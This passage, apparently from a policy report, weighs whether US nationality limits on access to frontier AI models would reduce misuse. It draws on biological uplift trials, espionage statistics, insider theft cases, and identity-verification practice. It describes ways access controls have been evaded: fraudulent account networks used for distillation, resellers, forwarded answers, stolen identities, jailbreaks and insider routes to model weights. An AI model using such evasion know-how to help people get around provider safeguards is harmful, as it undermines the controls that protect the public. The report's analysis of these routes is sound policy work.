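AI may still have helped novices in the trial, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered novices, to 2.62. The trial left out several obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. An earlier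 pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was too small to produce a statistically significant result.

A later paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), suggests that bad advice was part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations for the DNA task. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group who requested the right materials, but only 12 of them completed the task, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that many had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used a combination and method that could have worked. The success rate for the lab work itself may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models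 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift.

AI already gives novices a large uplift on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI a little more than tripled novices' accuracy on a set of biology tests, from about 5% to more than 17%. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds. AI made no clear difference on one test, which asked for long answers about virology.

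People with some training may gain more than complete beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that someone with university-level biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. No trial on this scale has yet compared such people with and without AI in a real laboratory. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying too much on the difficulty of laboratory work to prevent misuse, because the simplest route requires only basic skills.

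These findings suggest two groups that a biological access rule might need to stop. If models mainly help people who already have some training, the rule must stop biology students, technicians and scientists who intend harm and can get into a laboratory. The United States has many people with such training, and the FBI blamed an American government scientist for the anthrax letters of 2001. If newer models can guide a novice through the whole process, the rule must stop anyone with a strong enough grievance. Neither group has an obvious nationality. A US nationality limit would not restrict the Americans in either group, and a person's training, laboratory access and requests to the model would be better indicators of danger than nationality.

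### Why rare attacks cannot settle the question

The few people who would try to kill thousands or millions matter more than all the others, but there is the least data on them because hardly anyone has attempted the kind of attack that most worries governments. Only 28 of the 284 attacks and attempts in START's event database involved a biological agent. All of those since 2011 used a toxin, a poison that does not spread from person to person.

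A small sample could mislead badly even if every attacker in it were foreign. Suppose investigators found three people who had tried to start a pandemic, and all three were foreign. If 10% of such people were American, the chance of that result would be 0.9³, or 73%. Even if half were American, it would be 12.5%. With 28 people, the chance that all were foreign would still be about 5% if the American share were 10%. In the earlier example, Americans and foreigners were equally risky at a 10% American share, so it would take dozens of attempted pandemics for a count by nationality to show that foreigners were the riskier group.

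One group can produce many events, so the sample is effectively smaller than the number of events. The Chinese government reported 22 events by a single group for 1998, which is almost every event it reported for 1990 to 2024. Those 22 events are much better evidence about that group than about Chinese attackers in general.

Records of past attacks also include only people who had both the intention and some ability to act on it. Someone who wanted to start an epidemic in 2005 but didn't know how to begin would probably not appear in them. If AI provides that knowledge, new attackers may come from different places than past ones.

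Even detailed records may leave a person's intentions unclear. Gounder (2026) quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, in *Anthropic report*, her article on the five biology cases Anthropic disclosed. He said nobody could determine from the published details whether the research had any connection to a state weapons programme. He also said scientists might evade a country block to hide a weapons programme or simply to use the best tools for their careers.

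The evidence is thin, and population figures add little support for the limit. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if catastrophic intentions were spread evenly, 96% of those who hold them would be foreign. But an attacker also needs training, equipment and access to the model, which are all more common in the United States than in most countries. Even a 96% share would not make nationality very informative. With 90% of users foreign, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.07.

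### How much of each group a US limit would cover

The estimates below are for a US limit on all foreign nationals and don't account for people who get around it. The figure for terrorism inspired by foreign groups comes from the leaked Department of Homeland Security draft, which covered 82 people, most of them based in the US.

| Group | Share covered | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Profit-driven cybercriminals | About 90% | Derived from expert ratings of where criminals are based |
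| People who used or sought chemical, biological or radiological weapons | About 65% to 90% | Depends on how heavily the database over-represents US cases |
| People in terrorism cases inspired by foreign groups, mostly in the US | Under 50% | Small sample from one country |
| Attackers and suspects in the five chatbot cases | Probably two of five | Few cases, mostly from English-language news, and nationality often unreported |
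| People who would cause a biological catastrophe | Unknown | Almost no cases |

If nine out of ten users are foreign, refusing nine out of ten users at random would stop as many cybercriminals as the limit does. Against attackers who strike in their own country, the limit could protect Americans less than random refusal would, because it would exempt the people closest to American victims.

Among non-state threats, cybercrime is still the strongest case for sorting users by country, since a ransomware gang can attack an American hospital without leaving Russia, and Russia and a few other countries stand out in the experts' ratings. This supports a narrow limit on those countries, but it gives little support to a rule that also shuts out a hospital in Warsaw trying to defend itself against the same gang.

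## Insiders as the threat

Insiders already have authorized access to a developer's offices and systems, which outside spies and criminals would have to get into. The June order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees until officials exempted them two weeks later. Nationality is more informative about employees than about customers, because people born abroad make up a disproportionate share of the spies caught in the United States. But developers can control what employees access far more closely than what customers do, so they have alternatives to excluding people.

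### What an insider can do that a customer cannot

A customer can only send requests through the developer's safeguards, while an insider's options depend on their job.

| Action | Customer | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| Get help with an attack | Has to get past the safeguards | May have a version with fewer safeguards |
| Copy the model | Slowly and imperfectly, by distillation | Directly, with access to the weights |
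| Disable a safeguard | At most in their own conversations, with a jailbreak | Possibly for every user, or for one chosen account |
| Use an unreleased model | No | Yes, if the job requires it |
| Sell access | Can share an account until the developer closes it | Can run requests for an outsider or hand over internal passwords |

Unreleased models matter because the version staff use is typically more capable and less constrained than the public one, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Employees who test a model for dangerous abilities may even have the job of getting it to explain how to build a weapon.

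Theft of the weights would do the most lasting damage. The research organisation RAND (2024) explains why in a report on protecting them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, but a thief with the weights would avoid that expense. They would need only the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. It also notes that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked and could not be recovered.

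The weights are easier to guard than most secrets, however. They take up terabytes, so a developer has a good chance of noticing a large transfer. Most employees who use a model don't need to read its weights, and the developer can give them an interface that runs the model without letting them copy it. The architecture is much harder to protect. RAND notes that it is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many more people need to know it.

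### How outsiders reach insiders

RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways to steal model weights, most of which attackers have already used against other targets. Five of these methods rely on people: bribery and other ways of gaining cooperation, extortion, placing a candidate in a job, pressuring the organisation, and using access the organisation has approved. The experts disagreed widely about how feasible such methods are, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, including for many of the technical attacks on the list.

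Extortion is the best reason to think that nationality matters. A security service can threaten an engineer's parents if they live in its country, which it can't do to most people who grew up in Ohio. But the threat depends on where the family lives, not on the engineer's citizenship. It works just as well on an engineer who has become an American citizen, but not on a Chinese citizen whose whole family has emigrated.

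The other methods depend less on nationality. A bribe can tempt anyone with debts. An intelligence service that wants to place someone inside a company can choose an American or someone using a false identity. Some insiders also act without any foreign state behind them, for example because of a grudge against the company.

### Americans who spied

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a report for a US Defense Department research centre, covers 209 US citizens who committed espionage or related offences. It includes only Americans, so it cannot show whether foreigners spy more often. It is useful because many of the 209 had passed both a nationality test and a background investigation to get security clearances, which the US government normally gives only to citizens.

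Herbig found that 67 of the 209 began spying in 1990 or later. About 60% of this group volunteered, most often by contacting a foreign embassy. Of those who were recruited, 60% were approached by a foreign intelligence service and 40% by family or friends. Three-quarters of the group passed on information. Money was a motive for 28% of the group and divided loyalties for 22%.

Divided loyalties do have some connection with nationality. The Federation of American Scientists' summary of Herbig's previous report, published in 2008, noted that offenders since 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to be naturalised citizens and to have foreign ties. Even so, 65% of the American spies in that report were born in the United States. A rule that admits only citizens would exclude neither the naturalised spies nor those born in the country.

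An intelligence service can also wait for a recruit to become a citizen. Manuel Rocha, a Colombian-born US diplomat exposed in 2023, spied for Cuba for many years. The Center for Immigration Studies' *The Rocha Spy Case* cites evidence suggesting that Cuban intelligence recruited him before he became an American and encouraged him to join the Foreign Service. The centre, which campaigns for lower immigration, presents the case as a warning about naturalised citizens in general, but one diplomat is weak evidence about a group of roughly 25 million.

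Herbig worked mainly from public records, which omit spies who were never caught and cases the government kept quiet. Herbig also defines espionage broadly, including people who leaked secrets to the press, such as Edward Snowden, alongside agents of foreign governments.

### Spies by place of birth

*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) identified 1,485 people who spied or committed related crimes on US soil between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 (59.9%) were born abroad, 583 (39.3%) were born in the United States, and 12 had unknown origins. The study comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours more immigration.

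The annual chance that a native-born American spied and was caught was about 1 in 13.1 million. For a foreign-born person it was about 1 in 2.2 million, six times as high. In a separate Cato Institute analysis, the figure for people born in China was 1 in 404,000, about 32 times the native-born rate. These differences are much larger than those in the earlier example, which used invented user numbers for a popular chatbot.

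But excluding people by nationality would still miss many spies. The Cato Institute counted 276 people who spied for China, of whom 62% were born there and 24% in the United States. A company worried only about Chinese espionage could exclude everyone born in China and still miss more than a third of these spies. A rule based on citizenship would miss more, because it would not apply to anyone who had become an American citizen.

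Two of the people Nowrasteh describes had access through their work and would have passed a citizenship check. John Reece Roth, an American-born professor at the University of Tennessee, exported data on plasma technology for drones that he had developed under an Air Force contract. Mozaffar Khazaee, an Iranian-born US citizen, took material about military jet engines from his employer and tried to send it to Iran.

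Nowrasteh's broad definition of a spy makes the totals hard to interpret. More than half of the 1,485 people broke the Arms Export Control Act, which covers exports of weapons and information about them. In 281 of those cases the beneficiaries were in Mexico, and most were probably drug cartels. Leaving these cases out barely changes the share born in the United States, which is then about 40%. But many of the remaining people were also smugglers, not employees who stole their employers' secrets.

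The comparison also depends on who gets caught. The Justice Department began a programme in 2018 to find and prosecute Chinese espionage. Nowrasteh suggests that many people who spy for China are amateurs, who are easier to catch than trained officers. If the authorities are three times as likely to catch a foreign-born spy as an American-born one, the real difference in risk is twofold, not sixfold.

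Some of the accused may also be innocent. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, examines cases under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, the main US law against stealing trade secrets for a foreign government. It estimates that as many as one in five Asian Americans accused of spying may be innocent, compared with 11% of defendants with Western names. The estimate counts people who were not convicted of espionage, some of whom may have been guilty. The article accepts that part of the disparity in charges could reflect a real difference in offending.

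Wrongful accusations alone could not explain a sixfold difference. If the same error rates applied to the foreign-born and native-born people in Nowrasteh's count, correcting for them would reduce the ratio only to about 5.4. Unequal investigation could have a much larger effect, but nobody knows how large, because no count includes the spies who were never caught.

Even the highest rate is very low. If a laboratory's Chinese-born engineers were 1,000 times as likely to spy as Chinese-born people in the United States generally, about 1 in 400 of them would do so in a given year. That could justify careful protection of the weights, since one thief is enough, but it would be a poor reason to treat the other 399 as spies. Nowrasteh similarly concludes that the danger does not justify a ban on immigrants from China but does justify excluding individuals whom the authorities have reason to suspect.

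### A theft at Google and the anthrax letters

The best-known theft of AI technology by an employee fits the case for a nationality limit well. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. US prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. He avoided detection in part by copying the material into a note-taking app on his work laptop and converting the notes to PDFs. The files described the chips and software Google uses to train large AI models, but not model weights. Meanwhile, he took a role at one Chinese technology company and founded another. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

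A rule admitting only US citizens would have kept Ding away from those files, but a rule against "foreign persons" would have done so only if he had no green card. Google also had several chances to stop him. He moved files out of the company for a year and did not disclose his business ties in China. Prosecutors also said a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make him appear to be at work while he was in China. Checks on file transfers and outside business interests could have exposed him, and they would apply equally to an American who did the same.

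The anthrax letters of 2001 suggest that screening by nationality can miss a dangerous insider. Someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an American microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory in Maryland. He had authorised access to the bacteria and was responsible for the flask that investigators identified as the source of the spores. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case.

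In 2011 a National Academies committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with a link to the flask but less conclusive than the Justice Department had said. It concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The committee did not review the rest of the FBI's case or judge whether Ivins was guilty.

If the FBI was right, the deadliest biological attack in modern US history was carried out by an American insider with no foreign employer. A nationality limit would not have affected him. His job gave him the material, the equipment and the skill. An AI company that hires biologists to test its models for dangerous abilities could face a similar risk, although knowledge from a model would not provide the bacteria.

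### The allegations around Nvidia

A foreign service may also try to get information from a senior insider without placing anyone inside the company. An allegation of this kind emerged about the chipmaker Nvidia in autumn 2026. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records senators questioning Huang on 3 December about chip smuggling, sales to the Singapore company Megaspeed and his undisclosed relationship with former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Chief Seen As Target Of China Spy Plot* (2026) identifies Alice Huang as a Chinese national.

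*FBI Opens Criminal Investigation Into Nvidia* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a woman with whom Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had a relationship had extensive contact with China's main spy agency. Despite the headline, the investigation concerns whether she broke a law requiring foreign agents to register. Huang says he does not believe he gave her sensitive data or that Megaspeed diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). He never reported the relationship and says officials never warned him about her (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *Nvidia CEO says he never reported affair that raised Chinese spying concerns*).

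The allegations are unproven, but a nationality limit on staff would not prevent what they describe. Alice Huang was an outside contact and did not need a job at Nvidia. Jensen Huang has a high-level US security clearance, which the government normally reserves for citizens. A duty to report close foreign contacts would address this risk if people complied.

In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people with illegally selling AI servers to Chinese customers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The prosecutors called a Taiwan-based Nvidia manager the "central figure" in a scheme involving 130 servers. If the charges are true, some foreign staff do help evade US controls. But the manager allegedly sold hardware, and a rule about who may use a model would not have prevented that.

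### How export law handles foreign staff

American defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have employed foreigners around sensitive technology for decades. To do so while complying with the deemed-export rule, they usually adopt a technology control plan, a written set of procedures for who may access what and under which conditions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security expects such a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. An aircraft manufacturer might keep controlled drawings on a separate server and record who opens them. Controls on files are not enough for an AI company, because a model can generate controlled information that was never in a file. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* therefore recommends that laboratories log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. These logs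 would cover American insiders as well as foreign ones.

The same article proposes vetting people according to the harm they could do:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
- Those who use unreleased models, or test models for help with cyberattacks or weapons, would also undergo a review of their foreign contacts.
- The few who could move the weights or disable safeguards would face the most rigorous checks, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous monitoring. Reviewers would consider financial vulnerability as well as foreign influence.

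The review of contacts is adapted from a provision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on military technology. Under that provision, as under the Commerce Department regulation described at the beginning, nationality alone does not bar an employee from access. Certain transfers are permitted if the employee has a security clearance from the host government or if the company has screened them for "substantive contacts" with particular countries. Such contacts include regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or citizens, and business or financial ties. The provision applies to approved companies abroad, so an American laboratory can copy the screening test but cannot rely on the provision to license its own staff.

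A contacts test would have covered Ding's business activities in China and could also cover an American with similar ties. But it isn't fully independent of nationality, because almost every engineer who grew up in China is still in contact with Chinese citizens, such as their parents. If reviewers treated every phone call home as a warning sign, the test would in effect become a nationality limit. It works better if they look for contacts that give someone a reason or an opportunity to pass on secrets, such as an undisclosed employer.

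Vetting also has legal limits. Most leading US laboratories are based in California, where an employer that hires an outside investigator must tell the candidate about the inquiry, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that companies cannot share a counterintelligence assessment with the person they are assessing. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the laboratory only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the June order already lists help with vetting as support that agencies may offer AI companies. But a candidate who cannot see the evidence cannot correct a mistake, and the Economic Espionage Act cases suggest that mistakes may affect Asian Americans more often.

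Even a well-vetted employee may need a licence. Exceptions let nationals of partner countries receive some controlled technology without one, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Each licence application covers one person, who can't do the controlled work until officials decide. For military technology under ITAR, the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Nationality therefore still matters in ordinary export law, but mainly for access to specific information. A laboratory might have to exclude a Chinese researcher from tests designed to produce weapons information, but could still let them use the model for other work.

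The June order went much further. Officials had earlier suggested a similar measure, barring foreign employees of US laboratories from frontier models, but industry objections kept it out of the executive order of 2 June, according to reporting by The Information that *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites.

### What excluding foreign researchers would cost

About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to a Center for Security and Emerging Technology figure cited by Just Security. In MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, 38% of authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

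Neither figure measures the share of staff whom a nationality limit would exclude, because many foreign-born researchers are now citizens or permanent residents, and some foreign-educated ones were always American. The companies do not publish their own numbers. But even if only half of the 70% were still foreign nationals, the limit would remove about a third of the country's leading researchers from work on frontier models.

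Some of them would probably take their skills elsewhere. China actively recruits researchers through programmes such as Qiming, including people with no previous ties to the country. A ban meant to prevent leaks could cause some, because someone who leaves an American laboratory for a Chinese one takes what they remember about how the models work. RAND's point about architecture applies to them too.

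The security gain could still be large. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers who can all copy the weights, and 700 are foreign-born. Suppose each foreign-born researcher is six times as likely to steal the weights as each American-born one, as Nowrasteh's figures would suggest. The table compares ways to reduce the risk.

| Who can copy the weights | Number of people | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
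| Everyone | 1,000 | 100% |
| Only American-born researchers | 300 | 7% |
| 50 people whose work requires it, with the same mix of birthplaces | 50 | 5% |
| 50 American-born people whose work requires it | 50 | 1% |

Excluding the foreign-born researchers removes 93% of the risk. But much of that reduction comes from having fewer people with access, since excluding 700 people at random would remove 70%. A nationality limit would also remove less risk than the table shows, because naturalised citizens such as Khazaee would keep their access.

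Letting only 50 people copy the weights does slightly better than excluding everyone born abroad, and the other 950 can still use the model through an interface that does not expose the weights. It also works against a thief with no foreign connection. It is less effective against someone who misuses an internal model without copying it, since many researchers need to use the model for their jobs. For them, the laboratory would have to rely more on logs and vetting.

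The last row gives the best argument for considering nationality at all. Once only 50 people have access, choosing Americans for those jobs reduces the remaining risk from 5% to 1% and affects only about 35 foreign-born researchers. To do as well, vetting would have to remove nearly four-fifths of the risk among a mixed group of 50, and no public evidence shows whether it can. A government that fears the theft of a very dangerous model could reasonably require citizenship for these few jobs, as it does for most security clearances. That requirement would not justify stopping a Canadian engineer at the same company from using the model to write code.

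## Whether a nationality limit can be enforced

A laboratory can ask the few engineers who handle its model weights for their passports, but to enforce a nationality limit, a company that sells access to the public over the internet must know the citizenship of every user. Providers usually know little about who is sending a request. Anthropic could not determine its users' citizenship in June, so an order about foreigners led it to shut out Americans too.

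### What a provider learns from one request

Under Anthropic's summary of the June order, a Brazilian nurse living in Chicago on a work visa would lose access, while an American teaching in São Paulo would keep it. Both sign up with an email address and a phone number, pay by card and type a question. The provider also receives a network address, which shows roughly where the connection comes from.

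| Evidence | Nurse in Chicago | Teacher in São Paulo |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | No country | No country |
| Phone number | American | Brazilian |
| Payment card | American bank | Brazilian bank |
| Network address | Chicago | São Paulo |
| Driving licence | Illinois | São Paulo |
| Passport | Brazilian | American |

Without the passports, a provider would assume the nurse was American and the teacher was Brazilian. The other evidence shows where people live, bank and connect from, so a provider could use it to enforce a location rule, at least for users who don't disguise their connection. It is a poor guide to citizenship because many people live in countries where they are not citizens, including more than 20 million in the United States.

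The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that AI companies do not ask for nationality at sign-up. They could add the question, but a dishonest applicant could easily lie.

Even an identity document often doesn't establish a person's nationality. American states issue driving licences to foreigners who live there, and the card usually doesn't show citizenship. A US passport does prove citizenship, but roughly half of Americans don't have a valid one. Most of those without one could produce an American birth certificate, but it has no photograph to link it to the holder.

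A foreign passport doesn't prove that its holder is a foreign person under export law, because the holder may also be an American citizen or have a green card or refugee status. To find out, the provider would need a second document. It would also need to repeat the check from time to time, since a student on a visa this year may be a permanent resident next year.

### Company accounts and forwarded answers

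A business customer usually signs one contract and then decides which of its staff may use the model. If the customer builds the model into its own software, each request carries a key that identifies the company. Thousands of employees may share that key, and the provider may never learn their names.

Employers know more, because US law requires them to record whether each new employee is a citizen, a permanent resident or another kind of authorised worker. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify which foreign staff could reach the two models, including through autonomous agents that call a model in the background. Employers who do this carelessly can break anti-discrimination law. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export-control checks discriminated against non-citizens, partly by demanding unnecessary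 documents from permanent residents.

A permitted user can also pass answers on. The R Street Institute notes that nothing in the June order stopped an American from asking a question and forwarding the answer to a foreigner. The provider would see only an American using the service.

Forwarding works well for a few answers, such as an explanation of a software flaw. It is less practical for a largely automated operation like the Claude Code campaign, which would need to send steady traffic through the permitted account. That traffic would give the provider a better chance of noticing something unusual.

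### The identity checks now in use

Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may be checked when they try certain features or during routine security reviews. An outside company, Persona, handles the checks. In June, an Anthropic spokesperson said the privacy policy's new clause on identity documents applied only to a small subset of flagged accounts, whose owners could use the documents to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

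The checks now also help enforce Anthropic's location and ownership rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that, under a policy that took effect on 12 November, connecting from an unsupported region or reselling access can lead to an identity check. As of that date, Anthropic had not published how many people it had checked.

OpenAI verifies customers before they can use some models and features. Its *API Organization Verification* requires a physical document from a supported country and lets each person verify only one account or organisation. The process is stricter for Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, which gives approved users models that refuse fewer security requests. Individuals can apply for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, is for organisations and covers the specialised hacking models, according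 to an OpenAI help page.

| Check | What the applicant provides | Would it show citizenship? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, individual | Passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a selfie | Depends on the document |
| Claude, organisation | Registration details and a representative's photo ID | At most the representative's |
| OpenAI identity check | Photo ID from a supported country, which can be a residence or work permit | Depends on the document |
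| Daybreak Blue, individual | Identity check and a physical security key for signing in | Depends on the document |
| Daybreak Red, organisation | Information about the organisation and its security work | Not for most staff |

None of these published requirements makes citizenship a condition. A company that checks a passport learns the holder's nationality, but it would not have this information for people who used a driving licence. OpenAI's condition about the issuing country comes closest to a nationality test. A Russian who has just arrived in Berlin with only a Russian passport cannot pass, but a Russian who lives there can use a German residence permit.

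Some users believe Anthropic applies a nationality test. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen in New Zealand, a supported country, who said he lost his paid account immediately after uploading his passport. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia reported similar bans. Anthropic's policy lists supported places and doesn't mention nationality. The company had not commented on the complaints. Tech Times' *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone caused the bans.

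Holders of Chinese passports report mixed results. EconoTimes describes one user who passed a check on 31 October but lost the account after a second review on 12 November, while others kept their access. A simple ban on Chinese passports would not produce this pattern, although complaints on social media are a poor sample. Anthropic's system may treat the issuing country as one of several signs of where a person lives. The rule would then still be about location, but a Russian abroad would find it harder to satisfy than a German would.

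### How much evasion gets through

Anthropic's rules on location and ownership provide the best evidence about evasion, because many people and companies in China want to use Claude. When Anthropic announced the ownership rule in September 2025, it acknowledged that companies from restricted regions were still getting access.

Five months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic also found a single resale network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at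 once.

None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. OpenAI similarly complained to a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

The identity checks that began in April did not end unauthorised access. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to people affiliated with Alibaba took place between May and July and was about nine times as large as the three earlier ones combined. In July the Financial Times reported that several Chinese companies, including Ant Financial, had unauthorised access to Claude Code, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026).

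Smaller customers can buy access from resellers. *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (IANS, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of businesses in China sell it, including six of the 30 companies in one Beijing office building. IANS took these figures from a South Korean newspaper that drew partly on another outlet, so they are rough at best. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026) reports that sellers advertised Claude accounts in somebody else's name for 350 to 2,400 yuan (roughly $50 to $350), but did not guarantee that the accounts would survive later checks.

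Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 for violations of all kinds. *Claude封号简史*, a Chinese history of the bans published by TMTPost, reports that Anthropic's stock market prospectus attributes 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers the company later found to have broken any of its rules. That is $1.65 billion to $2.3 billion of about $33 billion in revenue. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of this came from unsupported regions. But a provider earns money from evaders until it catches them, which weakens its incentive to search thoroughly.

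All these figures describe evasion that Anthropic eventually noticed. They show that large groups got past the checks for weeks or months, but not what share of blocked users succeed.

### Workers with stolen American identities

Enforcing a nationality limit on company accounts would depend on employers knowing who their staff are. North Korea has repeatedly placed remote IT workers in American companies under false identities, mainly to earn money for its government.

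In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean IT workers. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, deceived 309 US businesses and brought in more than $17 million. The workers also applied for jobs at two US government agencies, generally without success.

These companies had hired the workers through a process that normally involves far more contact than opening an account with an AI provider. If one of them had bought access to a model for American staff only, its records would have listed the North Korean worker as an American. The same rule would have excluded a Canadian colleague with genuine papers.

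The government agencies' better record suggests that thorough vetting can work. But it takes time, and an agency hires relatively few people.

### Downloading encryption in the 1990s

The United States has tried to sort software users by nationality before. In the early 1990s it classified strong encryption as a munition, so a company or university that posted such software online risked exporting it illegally. A sponsored post on the website of ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security specialists, compares the dispute over Fable 5 with the one over PGP, an encryption program released in 1991. The federal government investigated PGP's author, Phil Zimmermann, for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges.

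The Massachusetts Institute of Technology offered PGP to Americans and Canadians from 1994. Its website asked visitors to confirm that they were US citizens or permanent residents, or Canadian citizens, and to promise not to export the program. Netscape asked for a name, address and phone number as well as a declaration of status before it released the strong version of its web browser, the market leader. Neither had a practical way to verify the declarations, and copies of PGP soon appeared on foreign servers.

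In December 1996 the Commerce Department issued a rule for websites offering strong encryption for download. Before allowing a download, a site had to check that the requesting computer was in the United States or Canada, warn the user about export controls and get the user to acknowledge the warning. The government settled for a location check, which a computer could do automatically, and did not require proof of citizenship.

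Most of these limits ended in January 2000, when the government let companies export ordinary encryption products to most countries after a single technical review. By then, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made outside the United States. The economic value of encryption also made the limits increasingly hard to sustain, according to the ISACA post.

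The encryption limits are a better precedent for open-weight models than for remote access, because nobody could take back a copy of PGP, while a provider can close the account of someone who lied about their nationality. For remote access, the limits mainly show that a provider can't rely on people to declare their nationality honestly.

### What an imperfect check still achieves

An identity check can be worth having even if determined people get past it, because it discourages people who won't spend much effort or money. Osawa, in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, reports that the co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code shortly after Anthropic's checks began, although he did not know if they were the reason. According to Antipov, Persona analysed more than 27 million selfies that its clients' checks had rejected as fraudulent in the first half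 of 2026. Such checks clearly stop many attempts, although Persona's clients come from many industries and the number of frauds the checks missed is unknown.

Repeated bans also make evasion more expensive. A person who had to replace a $350 account every week would spend about $18,000 a year, which most lone attackers couldn't afford but an intelligence service easily could. At the lowest advertised price, 20,000 accounts would cost about $1 million, a small sum for a company that hopes to save years of research.

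An average success rate can hide how poorly a check works against skilled attackers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 800 casual and 200 skilled attackers try to get past a check that stops 90% of the casual group and 10% of the skilled one. It stops 740 of the 1,000, or 74%. But if each skilled attacker would do 20 times as much damage as a casual one, the check prevents only 23% of the expected damage. It therefore suits a threat model of impulsive or poorly resourced attackers much better than one of foreign spies, who are the usual reason for a nationality limit.

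Identity checks also create useful records. A document and a selfie give investigators a starting point after an attack, and a provider can notice when one face appears on several accounts. Anthropic used technical data about requests to trace DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, which shows that evaders leave evidence even when they give false details. A record is less useful if it leads to somebody who sold their identity or had it stolen.

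Most of these benefits come from checking identity, regardless of whom the provider then excludes. An American criminal would also have to pay for accounts and leave records. A nationality limit also excludes foreigners who identify themselves honestly, but it doesn't exclude an attacker who uses a borrowed American identity.

### A public service and a small programme

The number of users largely determines how good a check can be. If a member of staff spent five minutes examining the documents of each of 100 million users, the work would take more than 8 million hours, or a year of full-time work for over 4,000 people. Software can do most of this work, but it makes mistakes. If it wrongly rejected 1% of honest users, a million people would lose access or have to appeal. OpenAI's Daybreak programme is much smaller, but a technical fault in its verification process still led the company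 to remove some individuals' access and ask them to apply again, according to an OpenAI troubleshooting page.

Checks are more practical for a programme with only 300 organisations. The developer could spend 20 hours on each, including phone calls and a look at who owns it, and three full-time staff could finish the work in a year. A 1% error rate would affect three organisations, and the developer could sort out each case by phone.

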